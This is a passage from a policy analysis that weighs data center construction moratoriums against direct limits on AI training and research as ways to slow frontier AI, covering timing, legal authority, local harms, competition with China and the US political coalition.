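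| Reversibility | Slow | Fast, with a possible jump in capability |
| Legal authority | Exists locally and in states, but a national freeze needs Congress | Mostly needs new laws |
| Harm to other computing | Large | Small |

A developer can stop a training run on the day a law takes effect, but a construction halt that spares half-built sites changes little for about a year. That is too slow if Amodei is right that AI agents could become far more dangerous within 6 to 12 months.

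Data center restrictions are an imprecise way to slow frontier research. The five leading developers used about 38% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If three-fifths of that went to research, frontier research used about 23% of the total. So a freeze that blocks a gigawatt of AI data centers would take only about a quarter of a gigawatt from frontier research, and less if the leading developers outbid other customers. A rule that also covers ordinary data centers is even less precise. Nat Purser points out in Asterisk that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and that business cloud sites can also meet the federal bill's test of 20 megawatts and dense racks.

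Even supporters of moratoriums accept that local ones shift some construction elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warns in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that city and county halts may push construction into areas with weaker protections. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, also from AI Now, describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. A direct limit still applies when a company moves to another data center, but it doesn't bind a competitor abroad.

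Data center construction is easier to check than how a company uses its compute. Satellite images can show new data centers, though not chip upgrades. An auditor needs a company's internal logs to tell whether it spent 20% or 26% of its compute on capability research.

Algorithmic progress weakens any rule that limits only megawatts or FLOP. A limit on capability applies regardless of how a developer reaches it, and a cap on research compute slows the search for better algorithms. This is probably the most important advantage of direct limits, since better algorithms may account for more than half of recent progress.

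A government can lift a direct limit in a day, which is useful if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared but a drawback if officials give in to industry pressure. A construction freeze keeps slowing AI for a year or more after it is repealed. That delay protects against a hasty repeal but prolongs the harm if the freeze was a mistake.

**Legal authority.** Local governments can already pause approvals while they revise their zoning rules, and AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* recommends pauses of at least 180 days. In Groton, Connecticut, such a pause led to a ban. Maine came close to a statewide halt, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, she did so only because it did not exempt one data center that already had approval. Federal officials have some power over how companies use models. According to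 Masley, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable and Mythos because of their cybersecurity capabilities. But a general cap on training or research would probably need a new law, as would a national construction freeze.

A data center freeze could harm other computing, since smartphone apps, websites and streaming also depend on data centers. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets and limited government, warns of fewer choices and higher prices in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026). Existing services would keep running under a freeze, so higher prices are more likely than fewer choices. A national freeze would also postpone a lot of investment. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 would cost about $1.4 trillion. Direct limits would make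 people wait longer for whatever better models could do in medicine or science, but they would not affect today's services.

### The safety case for stopping construction

Sanders presents his moratorium as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to his Senate office. When he announced it, he called AI "literally an existential threat" and complained that Democratic leaders were not taking the issue seriously enough, according to *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* (NOTUS).

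The practical argument for starting with data centers is that people can see them and officials already know how to stop them. A county board can refuse a permit without understanding how a model works. This approach also doesn't require AI companies to open their records, agree to a common standard or keep a promise. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues that the public has turned against data centers because that is where it has the most power, and that AI safety advocates should join in.

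Supporters also see a halt as something to trade for an AI law. Companies that now resist regulation would have a strong reason to want one if they could not build data centers without it.

A national freeze might create that pressure, but the halts now in force are much weaker bargaining tools because governors and counties control them, while Congress would have to pass the AI law. A company can also build elsewhere instead of bargaining, and Masley's impression is that the big AI companies mostly do. The U.S. Senate bill makes the trade harder because it sets so many conditions. A senator who would accept safety reviews in exchange for construction might still refuse to require union jobs or ban subsidies. A bill that ended the moratorium as soon as Congress passed a safety law would be a simpler trade.

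In September 2026, Sanders also proposed limiting AI development directly. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a low threshold, since "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. If Congress passed this bill, the construction freeze would no longer be necessary to start a pause, though it could still limit how fast AI progressed afterward.

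### The local case

People can object to a data center because of bills, water or noise without believing that AI is dangerous. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia, uses roughly 10% of the county's daily water. In The Dalles, Oregon, city officials who had signed a secrecy agreement with Google went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper. Ruddock, an advocate at the group Free Press, sees a moratorium as a way for a community to gain time and leverage against a much richer company.

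AI Now's argument for a national moratorium is also mostly about local harm. A new data center can raise electricity bills across a utility's whole territory, so a town that refuses one may still see its bills rise if a neighboring town accepts one. AI Now therefore wants a temporary national halt while states and utility regulators write protections, and wants to keep federal law from overriding stricter local rules.

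If a company agrees to pay for the damage its data center causes, that weakens the local case for restricting it but not the safety case. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights", which makes large sites cover their own costs and lets local governments block them. Rules like these could settle much of the local dispute without slowing AI, and might speed up construction by reducing opposition.

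### Objections and the supporters' replies

Purser compares the moratorium to a "double-bank shot" in billiards because it restricts buildings to restrict compute, and restricts compute to pause AI capabilities. Some of the effect is lost at each step. For example, the 2.3 GW of moratorium delays found by October 2026 would set AI back by less than a week.

Supporters can reply, with some force, that this is a reason to act nationally, which would prevent most of the leakage within the United States. Purser expects a federal moratorium to slow growth "at the margins", but the earlier estimates suggest that AI would keep only a quarter to just over half of its former pace. The forum post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. Under the growth account, a one-year freeze that also stopped half-built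 sites would delay it substantially but not pause it. The delay would be about ten months, because new sites would take another year to open.

Critics also ask what governments would do with the extra time. Rahm Emanuel, a former Chicago mayor and possible presidential candidate, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Turner Lee and West (2026) raise the same concern in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, and call for holding the companies accountable. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, describes blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut that leaves the harder work of democratic oversight undone.

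AI Now answers that a temporary halt gives governments time to write the rules, and Sanders's bill lists the laws he wants. Critics have more reason to worry about the state halts, at least on AI safety, because neither New York's environmental study nor Texas's audit covers what AI models can do.

Competition with China is the objection most likely to decide the matter in Congress. R Street sees New York's halt as a setback in the contest for technological supremacy, and the Washington Examiner article quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, as refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Senator Sanders replies in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that a superintelligent AI outside human control would be "humanity's problem", whichever country built it. His proposals would also restrict chip exports and direct the government to seek international agreements.

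The same objection applies to direct limits, and the strictest ones would use up the American lead faster than a construction freeze would. If American models start seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep their usual pace, a complete American halt would use up the lead in seven months. A construction freeze would use it up in about 16 months if American progress continued at 56% of its former pace, and in about nine months at 25%. The real times would probably be longer, because Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up.

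Supporters of moratoriums have a weaker answer to the economic objection. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026) that households should not pay for AI's power supply, but that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". He would make developers pay instead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also calls a moratorium a "policy sledgehammer". If the problem is electricity bills, charging developers is clearly cheaper than stopping them, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who want AI itself to slow down.

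### Do moratoriums help or hurt support for AI safety laws?

Even a moratorium that barely slows AI could change what Congress is willing to pass. One reader of Purser's essay argues that the federal bill builds a coalition by taking people's worries about jobs or the environment seriously while introducing them to the wider risks of AI. Purser fears that the bill could instead make AI safety look like a left-wing cause, when safety laws need support from both parties.

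Most Americans oppose having a data center nearby and worry about AI, but few connect the two. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yet Masley reports that when the news site Heatmap polled people and let them explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, very few gave a reason related to AI safety. The coalition therefore has many potential members, but opposition to data centers has not yet made many of them safety advocates.

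Opposition to data centers crosses party lines among voters. A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new ones (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio also had 21 of the 41 local data center measures on the November ballot. Voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that the issue can unite rural and urban communities.

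Members of Congress are much more divided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored them from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These scores are the best evidence for Purser's concern, since tying safety to data centers would link an issue where the parties are close with the one that divides them most.

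Some Republicans have broken with their party, though. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a national moratorium after the election. The Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania had already backed pauses in the summer, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Hasan cautions that many of Hawley's possible allies want to hold the industry accountable, which is different from wanting to stop construction nationwide.

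The election results are hard to interpret. Newsweek counts 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters, but the average Republican in Congress also leans toward supporting data centers, so a better test would compare the defeated members with Republicans who kept their seats. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the party's victories partly to anxiety about AI. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

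Hashim does expect the results to affect AI law. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and he thinks even a data center moratorium may be possible. President Trump would still have to sign either bill, and he has said that communities should reject data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". A testing and approval law therefore looks easier to pass than a moratorium.

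The backlash against AI safety that some critics predicted in the spring has not appeared so far. That doesn't show that moratoriums helped, because Democrats also campaigned on prices and corruption and benefited from Trump's unpopularity.

Masley also warns that voters may come to see a moratorium as the toughest possible stance on AI. A politician who supports one could then take the credit and feel no need to regulate models. Otterbein and Thompson's reporting gives this some support. They asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to stop AI development, and none endorsed it, while midterm candidates were quicker to embrace data center pauses. Sanders is a counterexample, since he proposed the construction halt first and the stricter limit on models later. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that when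 a group of House Democrats did so on November 17, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of costs, the grid and pollution.

### Who gains when compute is scarce?

A construction freeze would favor the large cloud companies that own most of the existing AI compute. A new AI company could not catch up by raising money to build its own data centers, so it would have to rent compute from those companies. Large companies would also find it easier to pay for workarounds. Nvidia, for example, has considered retrofitting old telephone buildings in response to the backlash, according to a headline in The Information.

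MacCarthy and Klaus think AI developers themselves could benefit if compute became scarce and expensive. Each developer now spends heavily on training because it fears a competitor will pull ahead, although existing models are good enough for most business uses. Scarce, expensive compute would make this race less attractive to all of them, and they could use more of their chips to serve paying customers.

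Masley expects nearly the opposite. He thinks training would continue while the public got slower and more expensive AI. In 2026, Anthropic limited customers' usage to protect research, which supports his view for brief shortages. MacCarthy and Klaus could still be right about a long freeze if investors became less willing to pay for research.

Different direct limits would favor different companies. If every company could use up to 20% of its compute for capability research, OpenAI would keep its advantage over Anthropic because it has more compute in total. A common ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let followers catch up. Smaller developers would therefore have more reason to support a ceiling, while the largest might prefer a cap on research compute or a construction freeze.

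### Would the two levers work better together?

Each lever offsets a weakness in the other. A direct limit takes effect immediately but lets unused chips accumulate. A construction freeze prevents this, but it takes effect slowly and leaves developers free to improve their methods. In the two-year example from the previous section, combining a construction freeze with a halt to training and research would cause a lasting delay of about 29 months, nearly twice the delay from either alone.

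A freeze would also keep a cap on research compute effective for longer. With total compute frozen, a company that had to cut its research compute by 70% would stay at that lower level for as long as both rules applied, instead of growing past its old level within a year. However, customers and other industries would bear the high cost of the freeze, even though the cap is aimed at research.

A cheaper combination would use permits to enforce direct limits. A state or the federal government could let companies keep building if they accept audits, report their compute use and obey limits on their models. Withholding permits would be a serious threat, since the Texas pause on grid connections could cost projects about $0.3 billion per gigawatt by the estimate cited earlier, or 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. The federal moratorium bill includes a limited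 version of this idea by letting the Department of Energy make future permits depend on compliance with the moratorium and its reporting rules.

Congress could write such conditions into law fairly easily. A state or county acting alone would have less leverage, because the developer could build elsewhere, and a court might question whether an AI model's abilities are relevant to zoning or clean air.
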